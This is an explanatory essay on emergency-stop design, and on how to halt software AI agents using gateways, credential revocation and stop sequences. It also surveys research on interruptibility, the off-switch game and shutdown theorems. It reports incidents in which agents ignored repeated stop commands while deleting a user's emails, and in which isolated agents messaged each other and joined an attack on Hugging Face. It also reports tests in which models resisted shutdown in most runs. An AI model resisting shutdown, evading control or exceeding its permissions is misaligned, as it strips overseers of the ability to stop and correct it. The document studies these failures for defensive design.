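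A train that stops safely can still endanger the next one coming up behind it on the same track. Under a Metropolitan Railway rule of 1898, the guard of a stopped train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he came to a signal box first, and place small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. A similar problem arises when machines feed one another. Under the older EU rules summarised in NIST's *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive*, an emergency stop in a complex installation may also have to halt equipment upstream and downstream.

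Where a train stops also matters. Perez notes that on current carriages, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers used the alarm but saw no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. Of the five properties, this case lacked a way to control the remaining threat.

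A halted train may also be safe for only a few hours. In July 2013 a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. After a fire in the locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes gradually lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people. A tester who checked only that the train had stopped would have passed it. When someone halts an AI agent that acts through software, the comparable danger may be tasks that were already scheduled.

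### Fail-safe design

In a fail-safe design, losing power or the control signal puts the machine into its safe state. A common example is a brake with springs that press it shut and an electromagnet that holds it open. If the power fails, the magnet lets go and the springs close the brake.

The emergency stop itself can work this way. ISO's 1996 edition requires that a break in an emergency-stop pull rope generate a stop command. Otherwise the rope could break unnoticed, and the next person to pull it would be unable to stop the machine. In the state machine, losing the signal counts as a stop command. The signal's return must not count as a reset, or a loose wire could halt and restart the robot several times a minute.

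People can follow a fail-safe rule without any electrical equipment. The Metropolitan Railway's drivers had to stop after running over a warning charge and then proceed with caution. If they received no further signal, the 1898 rules required them to treat the silence as a danger signal.

Perez reports that chemical plants are commonly designed so that the process moves towards its safe state when power or a signal fails, though the relevant standard does not require this. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that was built to reprogram the safety controllers. During the attack the controllers went into a failed safe state and shut the plant down, which led to the malware's discovery. The fail-safe design did not depend on anyone having foreseen that attack.

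Fail-safe design works only if the machine is safe without power. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, warns that a leaking hydraulic line can lose pressure and let a robot arm drop on a worker. The train at Lac-Mégantic had the same problem, since it needed a running engine to stay in place. Designers can sometimes change the hardware so that losing power does no harm, for instance by adding a spring brake to the arm. This is harder with a driverless vehicle, which may need power for steering and warning lights until it has left the traffic, so its designers have to provide a reserve power supply or a second system.

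Another drawback of fail-safe machines is that they stop more often, and some of those stops carry risks. Poretschkin and colleagues therefore distinguish fail-safe responses from fault-tolerant ones, which keep basic functions going through a brief fault. In one of their examples, a car can temporarily disregard a very uncertain detection of an object if the last known distance was large enough for the car's speed. Otherwise it should brake immediately. The right response to the same fault can therefore depend on speed. An object 80 metres ahead is eight seconds away at 10 metres per second, but less than three seconds away at 30.

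Fail-safe design also does not help when the equipment works but people misread the danger. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms indicated high pressure during a leak of toxic gas. The staff attributed the high pressure to a familiar problem with condensation in the pipes, and four workers died.

### What each application must set for itself

The rules for triggering and releasing a stop are largely the same across different machines. A single action triggers the stop, which takes priority and stays active until someone deliberately resets it. The machine then needs a separate start before it runs again. These rules can apply in the same form to an escalator, a warehouse robot and a chemical plant, even though the plant may take hours to go from Stopping to Stopped. A standard for AI systems could adopt them with few changes.

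The generic rules leave several blanks to fill in. For every fail-safe response, Poretschkin and colleagues require a record of what triggers it, the longest acceptable delay, the state the system should reach, where applicable how reliably it must get there, and how much damage is tolerable on the way. For the warehouse robot, the entries might look like this:

- Trigger: someone presses a stop control, or the vision system delivers no usable image for 0.2 seconds.
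- Delay: braking begins within 0.1 seconds.
- Safe state: the wheels are locked, the shelf is down and the lift has no power.
- Reliability: no more than one failed stop in a million.
- Tolerable damage: goods may fall off the shelf, but the robot must not injure anyone.

Only the first two entries look the same for most robots of this type. Lowering the shelf is sensible on a level floor, but it could crush someone lying beside the robot. The reliability figure depends on how often people walk in front of the robots, and the tolerable damage depends on whether the shelves hold towels or bottles of acid. If a fail-safe response can cause damage, the catalogue also requires evidence that the provider considered alternatives and chose the least harmful one.

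Poretschkin and colleagues require tests that deliberately trigger each fail-safe response, including the switch from operating despite a fault to halting. They require another test after the system is installed where it will be used and before it goes into operation, in which it must detect each relevant kind of malfunction and respond correctly. The robot's manufacturer can run the first tests on its own premises, but the later test needs the deployer's ramps, racks and conveyor belts.

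A manufacturer can still state the conditions under which its halted robot is safe, such as a floor with a slope of at most three per cent, a load of up to 500 kilograms and a halt of up to 24 hours. A tester can then check the robot at those limits without knowing which warehouse it will be used in. The deployer has to check that the warehouse stays within those limits, and find another way to make the robot safe on any ramp that is too steep.

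## Stopping an AI agent that acts through software

The warehouse robot's wheels, lift and controller are in one machine, so a single control can stop them all. The parts of an AI agent usually run on several computers belonging to different companies, and its actions affect other computers as well, so halting one part may leave the rest running.

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an agent to buy stock for its 400 shops. The model runs on its developer's servers. The agent program runs on a server that the chain rents from a cloud company, and it holds the credentials (passwords and digital keys) for the chain's bank account, email and suppliers' ordering systems. When a shop runs low on something, the model requests an order, and the agent program places it and pays. The main agent has also started a sub-agent, a second run of the model that emails suppliers to ask for discounts, and set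 up a scheduled job that reorders fresh food at two o'clock every morning.

A supplier begins selling juice by the case of twelve instead of by the bottle. The agent keeps ordering the same quantities for each shop, so every order costs about twelve times what it should. By the time a buyer at head office notices, dozens of paid orders have gone out, and she has to stop the agent before it sends the rest.

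Agents already on sale can work this way. Soldani (2026) writes in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that Anthropic's coding agent can schedule its own future work, run unattended in the cloud and delegate to up to a thousand copies of itself in a single run.

### Six places to halt it

Perez identifies six places where someone could stop a running agent, and says there may be more. The table applies them to the purchasing agent.

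| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there achieves | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's provider | The model produces no further requests | The agent program carries out requests it has already received |
| The interfaces to tools and services | The deployer, here the chain | The agent loses access to the bank, the email account or a supplier | The agent program may retry, or reach the same end by another route |
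| The agent program's server | The chain or the cloud company | The agent program stops running | Parts on other servers keep working, and the program can start again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | The model's provider | The model answers no requests | The agent program keeps running, with some actions already under way |
| The processors in those servers | The chip maker or a regulator | The model cannot run on the withheld processors | Anything that runs on other hardware |
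| The power supply | The electricity company or data centre | The equipment at that site goes dead | Everything at other sites |

None of the six halts brings back an order that a supplier has already received. Perez calls such effects the "blind spot of stop".

To halt an agent at the model, the provider can close one customer's account, but if it withdraws the model or shuts down the servers, every customer loses access to the model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Such a withdrawal could disable many products at once, because nearly all the agents surveyed in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rely on just three families of models.

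The two o'clock job might still run if the model becomes unavailable. It will fail if it calls the model each night to decide what to order, but it will run as usual if the agent wrote it as an ordinary script with fixed quantities.

The interfaces are the most useful place for the chain to stop the agent, because the chain controls them and can close them without help. The model's requests are only text until the agent program acts on them, so revoking a credential works whatever the model produces. But the chain has to close every route, because if it blocks only the juice supplier's ordering system, the agent may send the next order by email.

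Shutting down the server that runs an agent program may not stop the agent. Cloud companies offer services that automatically restart a program when it fails, and such a service may treat a deliberate shutdown as a failure. A sub-agent may also be running on a different server.

The processors and the power supply are too far removed from the juice order to be practical places to stop it. Export controls on chips restrict who may acquire them, but do not halt a model that is already running. Perez describes proposals for processors that would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their authorisation. This design is fail-safe, like the spring brake, but it would also halt everything else running on those processors. Cutting the power can also corrupt the logs, which the chain will need to find out what the agent bought.

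A group of agents can sometimes be stopped by closing a channel they use to communicate. In a July 2026 incident, according to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a security test exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could have halted the group by closing the store if it had known about the messages. Instead, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Any company that an agent deals with can block the agent's actions to some extent. The juice supplier, for example, could refuse an order twelve times the usual size, although it has little reason to.

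### A stop sequence

According to Perez, no law specifies the order in which to halt the parts of an agent. The juice case shows why the order matters. If the buyer first has the agent program's server shut down, the sub-agent keeps sending emails, the two o'clock job stays in the cloud company's scheduler, and any list of sub-agents that the program kept only in memory is lost. If she first asks the model's provider to close the account, the agent program can still carry out the requests it has already received.

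A better sequence begins at the interfaces:

1. Block new actions.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials.
3. Stop sub-agents and queued jobs.
4. Preserve the logs.
5. List the effects that need repair.
6. Restart only when a person confirms it.

The block comes first because it is fast and easy to undo. It works best if all the agent's requests to the bank, the email account and the suppliers pass through one piece of software, a gateway. An administrator can then set the gateway to refuse them all. That rule covers the main agent, the sub-agent and the scheduled job, and would also cover a thousand copies of the agent.

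Revoking the credentials stops requests that bypass the gateway. It takes longer because the bank, the email service and each supplier have to cancel their own keys. Changing a password may not be enough, because many services check it once and then issue a token, a temporary pass that the program can use until it expires. If the bank's token lasts an hour, an agent that makes 20 payments a minute could order juice for all 400 shops before it expires. The administrator therefore has to cancel the tokens too, or have the bank suspend the account's access.

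By this point the sub-agent and the two o'clock job can no longer do anything outside the chain's own systems. The administrator still has to stop them, because they would start work again as soon as someone restored the credentials. This involves turning off any automatic restart, ending each sub-agent, deleting or suspending the job, and cancelling queued payments. Doing this while the main program is still running is safest, because its list of sub-agents and jobs is still available.

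Saving the logs comes before the final shutdown of the server because a rented server may lose its temporary files when it closes. Ideally, the program will have been copying its log all along to a place that the agent cannot write to. Perez recommends keeping essential records beyond an agent's access, because an agent that can edit them can damage them before anyone stops it.

To list the effects, the chain can compare the agent program's log with the bank's and the suppliers' records. If the log contains 39 payment requests but the bank recorded 37 payments, someone has to find out whether the other two failed or are still on their way. Someone also has to read the sub-agent's emails, since it may have promised a supplier more business in return for a discount. Good logging makes this much quicker. Soldani notes that every event Claude Code raises while processing an instruction can carry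 that instruction's identifier, so an investigator can find everything that followed from it.

These steps can overlap. If the juice lorries leave at five o'clock, somebody should phone the supplier while the administrator is still copying logs.

The last step is easy to get wrong, because developers often want interrupted work to resume by itself. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of scheduled tasks in Cowork, its desktop agent. If the computer is asleep or the application is closed when a task is due, Cowork skips the task and runs it automatically once the computer wakes or the user reopens the application. A user who closes the application to prevent a task therefore only postpones it. The *Release notes* (2026) for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, include a similar feature in September, which resumes eligible interrupted tasks after a restart.

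Resuming is useful after a power cut, but after a deliberate stop it is the move from Stopped to Running that the five properties of a stop function forbid. The agent program therefore has to record whether a task ended by accident or because a person stopped it, and keep that record through a restart. The purchasing agent should run again only after someone has corrected the pack size, checked the queue and issued new credentials.

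### What a safe state means for an agent

The AI Act requires a halt "in a safe state" but does not define one. Perez adds that whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on which parts someone stopped and what they preserved at each step. For the purchasing agent, four conditions seem necessary:

- The bank, the email service and the suppliers refuse every request from the agent's accounts.
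- No sub-agent, job or queue can act later.
- The chain knows what the agent has already done outside its own systems.
- Somebody has taken over the work that cannot wait, such as ordering fresh food.

A tester can check the first two on a test system. The tester triggers the stop while several sub-agents are running, leaves the system overnight so that the job scheduled for two o'clock comes due, restarts the server, and counts the requests that get through. None should get through.

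The other two conditions depend more on how the system is used. The chain needs its suppliers' records to complete its list of effects. People can take over the ordering only if the chain still employs some who know how to do it, and the chain cannot find that out by testing the software.

An agent can also be partway through a task when the stop arrives. If it is moving the chain's milk order to a cheaper dairy and has cancelled the old order but not yet placed the new one, blocking all new actions leaves the shops without milk. The chemical plant has a similar problem when an abrupt halt also stops the cooling pump. One remedy is to let the agent finish a few named operations before the block takes full effect, but then the stop no longer has complete priority, and one of those operations might be the faulty one.

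It is usually better to arrange the work so that an interruption at any point does the least harm. If the agent has to place the new milk order before it cancels the old one, a stop between the two leaves the chain with too much milk rather than none. A programmer can build in that sequence and a tester can check it, but someone who knows the business has to decide whether too much milk or none is worse.

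### How much happens before the halt

Even a perfect stop function takes effect only some time after the trouble begins. The delay has four parts: noticing the fault, deciding to stop, reaching the control, and propagation, which is the time the command takes to reach every part of the agent. If the agent acts at a steady rate *r*, the number of actions that get out is

*N* = *r* × (*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>reach</sub> + *t*<sub>propagate</sub>).

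Suppose the purchasing agent makes 20 payments a minute. The buyer takes 60 seconds to notice the first wrong order, 20 to decide what to do, and 20 to open the control panel and press stop. The command then takes 10 seconds to take effect. In those 110 seconds, the agent makes about 37 payments. The table shows the effect of various changes.

| Change | Delay | Wrong payments that leave |
|---|---|---|
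| None | 110 seconds | About 37 |
| The command propagates instantly | 100 seconds | About 33 |
| An alarm cuts noticing to 5 seconds | 55 seconds | About 18 |
| The buyer is in a meeting and notices after 20 minutes | More than 20 minutes | All 400 |
| The agent may make only 2 payments a minute | 110 seconds | About 4 |
| The bank holds each payment for 5 minutes, and the stop cancels held payments | 110 seconds | None |

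The first change is the only one that improves the stop function, and it prevents just three or four payments. An engineer could spend months making the stop command propagate faster and prevent less damage than an alarm for unusually large orders would. An agent that acts quickly therefore needs a rate limit or a holding period as well as a stop function, because both reduce the damage even when the buyer is slow to respond.

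The holding period helps only if the stop also applies to the held payments. If the bank is holding 37 payments and the chain halts only the agent program, the bank will release all 37 when the five minutes are up.

As with the warehouse robot, a stop command takes much longer to propagate if the program checks for one only between tasks. A gateway avoids this delay because it checks every request as it passes through.

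A single programmer can build some of these controls. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tested an external hard stop with a cap on the number of steps, a spending limit, a pause that waits for human approval, and a breaker for agents stuck in a loop. He recommends that such controls "fail closed", meaning the agent is not allowed to act if the control is unavailable. Because these are one practitioner's experiments, they are better evidence that the controls can be built than that they would work across a large company.

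The spending ceiling works whether or not the buyer or anyone else is watching. If a wrong order costs €2,400 and the ceiling is €50,000, the agent can pay for at most 20 orders. But the chain has to set the ceiling high enough for a normal day's purchases, and on a busy day before Christmas that may still allow many wrong orders of juice.

### When a stop command is only a message

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, connected OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so, but it began deleting messages. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of what she wrote to it. At 6:00 in the evening she asked what was going on, and then she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the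 computer that hosted it.

The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails. Both accounts rely on Yue's own report, though the screenshot supports her statement that the agent ignored commands.

Yue said that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent program shortens the record of a long conversation to fit the amount of text the model can handle. The shortened version left out her original instruction. This explains why the deletions started, but not why three later commands failed.

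A change to the software points to a likely cause of that failure. Version 2026.2.24 expanded the list of phrases that the agent program treats as a command to stop (OpenClaw, 2026). The additions include "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had used. Before the change, the program probably passed those messages to the model as ordinary conversation without halting anything itself.

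The new phrases help, but a list of phrases is a poor stop control. The program still requires the phrase to stand alone, and the notes don't list "Stop don't do anything" among the additions. A frightened user should not have to remember the right wording, and an emergency stop on machinery avoids this problem because a single press always means stop.

Yue's case also shows how long the third part of the delay can be. The control that worked was on the computer, and she was somewhere else. About two minutes passed between her first command and her last, in which time the purchasing agent would have made 40 payments, and she still had to reach the machine.

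Guidance from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 addresses this weakness. It defines interruptibility as the ability of people to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, using mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. Under the guidance, developers should build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. A stop button that makes the gateway refuse all requests would meet this condition, but a message asking the model to stop would not, however firmly it is worded. Singapore's media development authority, IMDA, likewise advises that kill switches for OpenClaw should run on a separate layer that the agent cannot alter.

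Soldani makes a similar distinction for Claude Code. Written instructions to the agent are advisory, whereas permission rules, sandboxes (closed-off areas where the agent has to work) and operating-system isolation are enforced. He considers confusion between these layers the most common cause of loss of control.

The Singapore guidance also calls for graduated intervention, in which an agent can be slowed down, paused, isolated or ended completely. This could shorten the second part of the delay. A buyer who is unsure whether the juice orders are wrong may hesitate to halt purchasing for 400 shops, but she loses little by slowing the agent to one payment a minute while she checks. The guidance lets deployers set the thresholds in proportion to the anomaly and their own tolerance of risk.

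Its division of responsibility is less convincing for an agent like this one. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is supposed to halt it and, where necessary, undo its effects there. The chain and the cloud company control the server, but the juice orders are in the supplier's system, where neither can delete anything.

An agent that obeys a stop command too readily is also a problem. Perez recounts a case in which an agent followed a stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator's privileges. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez concludes that a stop command for an agent needs authentication.

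This conflicts with the rule for machinery that nobody should need a password in an emergency. One compromise is to require different checks for different steps of the stop sequence. Blocking new actions is easy to undo, and a false alarm delays the chain by only a few minutes, so anyone in the purchasing office could have a button for it. Revoking credentials and deleting jobs take longer to undo, so they could be left to an administrator who has logged in. Restarting the agent should require the strictest check. The compromise works less well where even a short halt is dangerous, as it might be for an agent that manages a hospital's oxygen supply.

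### What developers disclose

A company choosing an agent would want to know how its stop function works. Staufer and colleagues looked for this information on 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They used public documents and correspondence with the developers to record 45 items about each agent, including its emergency stops.

The Index found no public information for 135 of the 240 items it classes as safety-related. It lists emergency stops under autonomy and control, so that figure may not include them. But Perez, summarising the Index, reports that most developers also disclose almost nothing about oversight or stop features.

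These findings are about what developers disclosed, and an undisclosed stop function may work well. Staufer and colleagues looked at some of the interfaces but did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments. Many of the products will have changed in the year since.

The supermarket chain can see for itself whether there is a stop button, but it cannot easily tell whether pressing it also ends sub-agents, cancels scheduled jobs and keeps the agent stopped after a restart. If the developer does not publish this information, the chain has to run its own tests before it gives the agent a bank account.

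### Is the halt that the law assumes feasible?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. In their view, the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be divided between clearly defined parties. An agent that picks its own tools and starts other agents fits none of these assumptions well. A stop button may therefore have no single thing to halt. Perez likewise finds that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operators can each stop part of an agent, but none can stop all of it.

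Article 14 probably would not apply to the purchasing agent, because buying stock is not a high-risk use under Annex III. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The same technical question would arise for an agent that is covered, such as one that screens job applicants and sends rejections.

With a gateway in place, the objection is weak. The chain can block all new orders, payments and emails within seconds, without help from the model's provider, the chip maker or the electricity company. The model is still running on its servers, but it cannot affect the chain without the gateway. The 37 orders still with the supplier are a matter for repair. A law that requires a halt can reasonably mean that the agent stops acting, even if some of its components are still switched on.

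The objection is much stronger if the chain gives the agent a payment card and a web browser and lets it find new suppliers. The agent may then open accounts on websites that nobody at the chain has heard of. Freezing the card stops card payments, but the agent can still place orders through an account that offers 30 days' credit. The sub-agent may also have rented a server. A stop function cannot reach parts of the system that the person using it doesn't know about, and a provider cannot test it against websites that the agent has yet to find.

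Stopping one company's agent does not stop other companies' agents that are acting on its messages. If a wholesaler's agent reads the sub-agent's emails about larger volumes and starts ordering fruit from growers, it will keep running after the purchasing agent is halted. Something like the railway's system of warnings would be needed, so that one stop triggered others. Perez finds no law that requires companies sharing a deployment to cooperate. The AI Act requires a written agreement between a provider and its suppliers, but the agreement does not have to cover what they owe each other during a stop.

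Whether an agent can be stopped therefore depends largely on decisions made before it was switched on. A provider can build the gateway, and a tester can confirm that nothing passes through it after a stop. The deployer then must not give the agent any way around it. But an agent confined to known suppliers will never find a cheaper one, and some companies will decide that the discounts are worth more than a dependable stop.

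The agent must also be unable to change the gateway. If the agent program runs with administrator rights on the gateway's server, it could carry out a request from the model to lift the block like any other request.

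## Whether a model can be made to accept being stopped

A gateway that refuses every order works regardless of what the model outputs, provided the model cannot get the block lifted. A gap in the gateway would matter much less if the purchasing agent's model reliably stopped working on request and never tried to get the block lifted.

*Human Control* (2023), a paper that defines shutdown mathematically, uses one variable for the AI's decision to obey and another for whether the system and its sub-agents have shut down. Either can happen without the other. A model can reply "Stopping now" while a job it scheduled is still set to run. A model can also keep submitting purchase orders for hours but buy nothing because the payment gateway rejects them all. Shutdown resistance, in which a model interferes with an attempt to halt it, concerns the decision to obey.

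### Learning from interruptions

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system receives numerical rewards for what it does and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. An interruption usually reduces its reward, so it may learn to avoid interruptions without anyone intending it.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, so it ought to go out. But it rains half the time, and then somebody shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. The average reward for going out falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside. If it could disable its off switch, doing so would increase its average reward.

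A learning system is safely interruptible if interruptions during training have no lasting effect on what it learns. It neither avoids nor seeks interruptions, and in the long run it behaves as well as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again. When someone presses a robot's stop button, a built-in rule replaces the robot's chosen action with another, such as standing still, whether or not the robot would have chosen it.

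Whether a system has this property depends on a detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × (the highest *Q* of any action available in the next situation)
- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × (the *Q* of the action the system actually takes next)

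Here *r* is the immediate reward and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot enters an aisle, which earns no immediate reward, and a supervisor halts it there. Delivering a shelf in the aisle has an estimated value of 10, standing still has a value of 0, and *γ* is 0.9. Q-learning's target for entering the aisle is 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it uses the value of the best available action, delivering the shelf, even though the halt prevented it. Sarsa's target is 0, because it uses the value of what the robot actually did, which was stand still. After enough halts, a robot trained with Sarsa will keep out of the aisle.

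Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also make Sarsa safely interruptible with a small change. After an interruption, the modified version updates its estimate with an action it would have chosen itself instead of the one the interruption imposed.

The proofs assume that the robot can reach every situation from every other and that it never stops exploring. They also require some presses of the button to have no effect early in training, because a robot that people always halted at the same spot would never learn what lies beyond it. The chance that a press works rises towards certainty only over time. This would be unacceptable in an emergency stop, so a robot in training would need a separate one.

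It is also unclear whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly, without a table of estimates. This gap has become more important since 2016 because developers commonly train language models with such methods. Safe interruptibility also removes only what a system learns from past interruptions. A language model that nobody has interrupted can still work out from its instructions that a halt would leave the task unfinished.

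### The off-switch game

A system that can foresee being stopped needs a reason to allow it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether the system's uncertainty about what people want could provide one. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. It can act immediately without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

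Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a bulk order of juice. It puts the chance that the order is worth +10 to the supermarket chain at 0.6, and the chance that it is worth −10 at 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If the agent waits for a buyer who never makes a mistake, she approves the order when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting is worth

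0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human makes no mistakes, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting helps because the human's decision gives the robot information. A random power cut from lightning would give the robot no information about the order, so it would gain nothing by allowing for one.

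Real buyers make mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, she approves a good order with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

| Buyer's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | Equal |
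| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Act |

The threshold of 0.4 is the probability the agent assigns to the order being bad. If the agent thinks the order is good with probability *p*, where *p* is at least a half, and that the buyer errs with probability *e*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is better only while *e* is below 1 − *p*, so the agent defers only if it thinks the buyer is less likely to be wrong than the agent itself is. An agent that is 95 per cent confident will bypass any buyer it expects to err more than one time in twenty.

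With a normal distribution for the robot's beliefs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the advantage of waiting as

Δ = *σ*² × *S* − |*μ*| × *C*.

The mean *μ* and variance *σ*² describe the robot's estimate of what the action is worth. *S* is how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, and *C* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is unsure of the action's value and the human's decisions closely follow the true value.

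Sometimes a robot should not defer. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. But the same reasoning applies to an adult the system merely judges unreliable. A recruiter with 400 applications to read before Friday makes more mistakes than a rested one. Under this model, poor working conditions therefore also weaken the system's reason to defer to her.

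Making the robot extremely unsure of itself would not solve the problem, because it would then do little useful work. The game also covers only one decision, and in it the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could find out some other way whether the order was good, it might do better to disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

Later papers extended the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves it for any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each know things the other does not, and giving either of them more information can increase or decrease how much the AI defers. On this analysis, the better information for overseers that Article 14 requires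 does not guarantee a more deferential system, though it is worth having for other reasons.

### Why stopping may have to outrank everything else

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, has proved theorems that suggest the difficulty is more general. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the assumptions. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed, and its preferences meet six conditions:

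- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better.
- It does not mind how probability is divided among outcomes it likes equally.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.
- It cares about results, and not about whether it tampered with the button on the way.

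Thornley concludes that if such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers what follows a press, it will try to cause one. Suppose finishing the stock orders is worth 10 to the purchasing agent and a shutdown is worth 0. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone presses it half the time, so the average is 5. If interfering cuts the chance of a press to 0.1, the average rises to 9. Only an agent that is exactly indifferent between the two outcomes has no reason to interfere.

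*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises a second result: an agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether it is stopped.

The theorems apply only to agents that meet their assumptions. Existing models may not meet them, and a designer can try to build an agent that violates them. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject the condition that the agent does not care about tampering. He also distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has made a request. For example, his dog would rather eat something revolting it has found in the street, but drops it when he asks.

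Benavoli and colleagues build the shutdown request into the agent's preferences. Their agent adds the value of its work to a bonus, *γ* (unrelated to the *γ* in Q-learning), for following the current instruction. It earns the bonus by shutting down if someone has told it to, and by staying on if nobody has. Rewarding it for staying on matters because an agent that earned a bonus for every shutdown would try to cause shutdowns.

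The bonus has to exceed anything the agent could gain by ignoring the instruction. If one order is worth at most 10, a bonus of 11 is enough. But if the agent still has 400 shops to supply, it could gain up to 4,000 by carrying on, so 11 is too little. Whatever fixed bonus the designer picks, a long enough list of tasks will outweigh it. With an infinite bonus, the agent could no longer tell good work from poor work, because infinity plus 5 is the same as infinity plus 7.

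Benavoli and colleagues give the agent two scores, the first for compliance and the second for the value of its work. The second score matters only when agents tie on the first. An agent that stops and earns nothing, (1, 0), ranks above one that ignores the instruction and earns 4,000, (0, 4000). If two agents both comply, (1, 7) ranks above (1, 5). Philosophers call this lexical priority. It resembles the rule in machinery that a stop function takes priority over all other functions.

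The claim that no finite bonus suffices holds only if the work at stake is unlimited. If the agent could never handle more than 400 orders before someone renewed its authorisation, a bonus of 4,001 would be enough. Strict priority is also awkward when the agent is uncertain. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that an unread message tells it to stop, the agent has a reason to check its messages before every payment, because no number of juice orders can outweigh compliance. Benavoli and colleagues recognise a similar problem with the rule "do not kill", which, taken strictly, would forbid driving. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and the people or systems around the agent can take over safely, as a pilot does when the autopilot is off. In a chemical plant, however, arranging that safe takeover takes most of the effort.

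A more practical difficulty is getting the ranking into a model. An engineer can write a priority rule into a robot's controller, but a language model gets its priorities from training. Benavoli and colleagues show how training on people's preferences could go wrong. If the examples leave out whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the system learns to prefer staying on or switching off in general, whichever was more common in the data. Thorstad adds that the available technical solutions carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make the system worse at its job.

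### What tests of models have found

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the experiment that drew most attention to the subject. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the test, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

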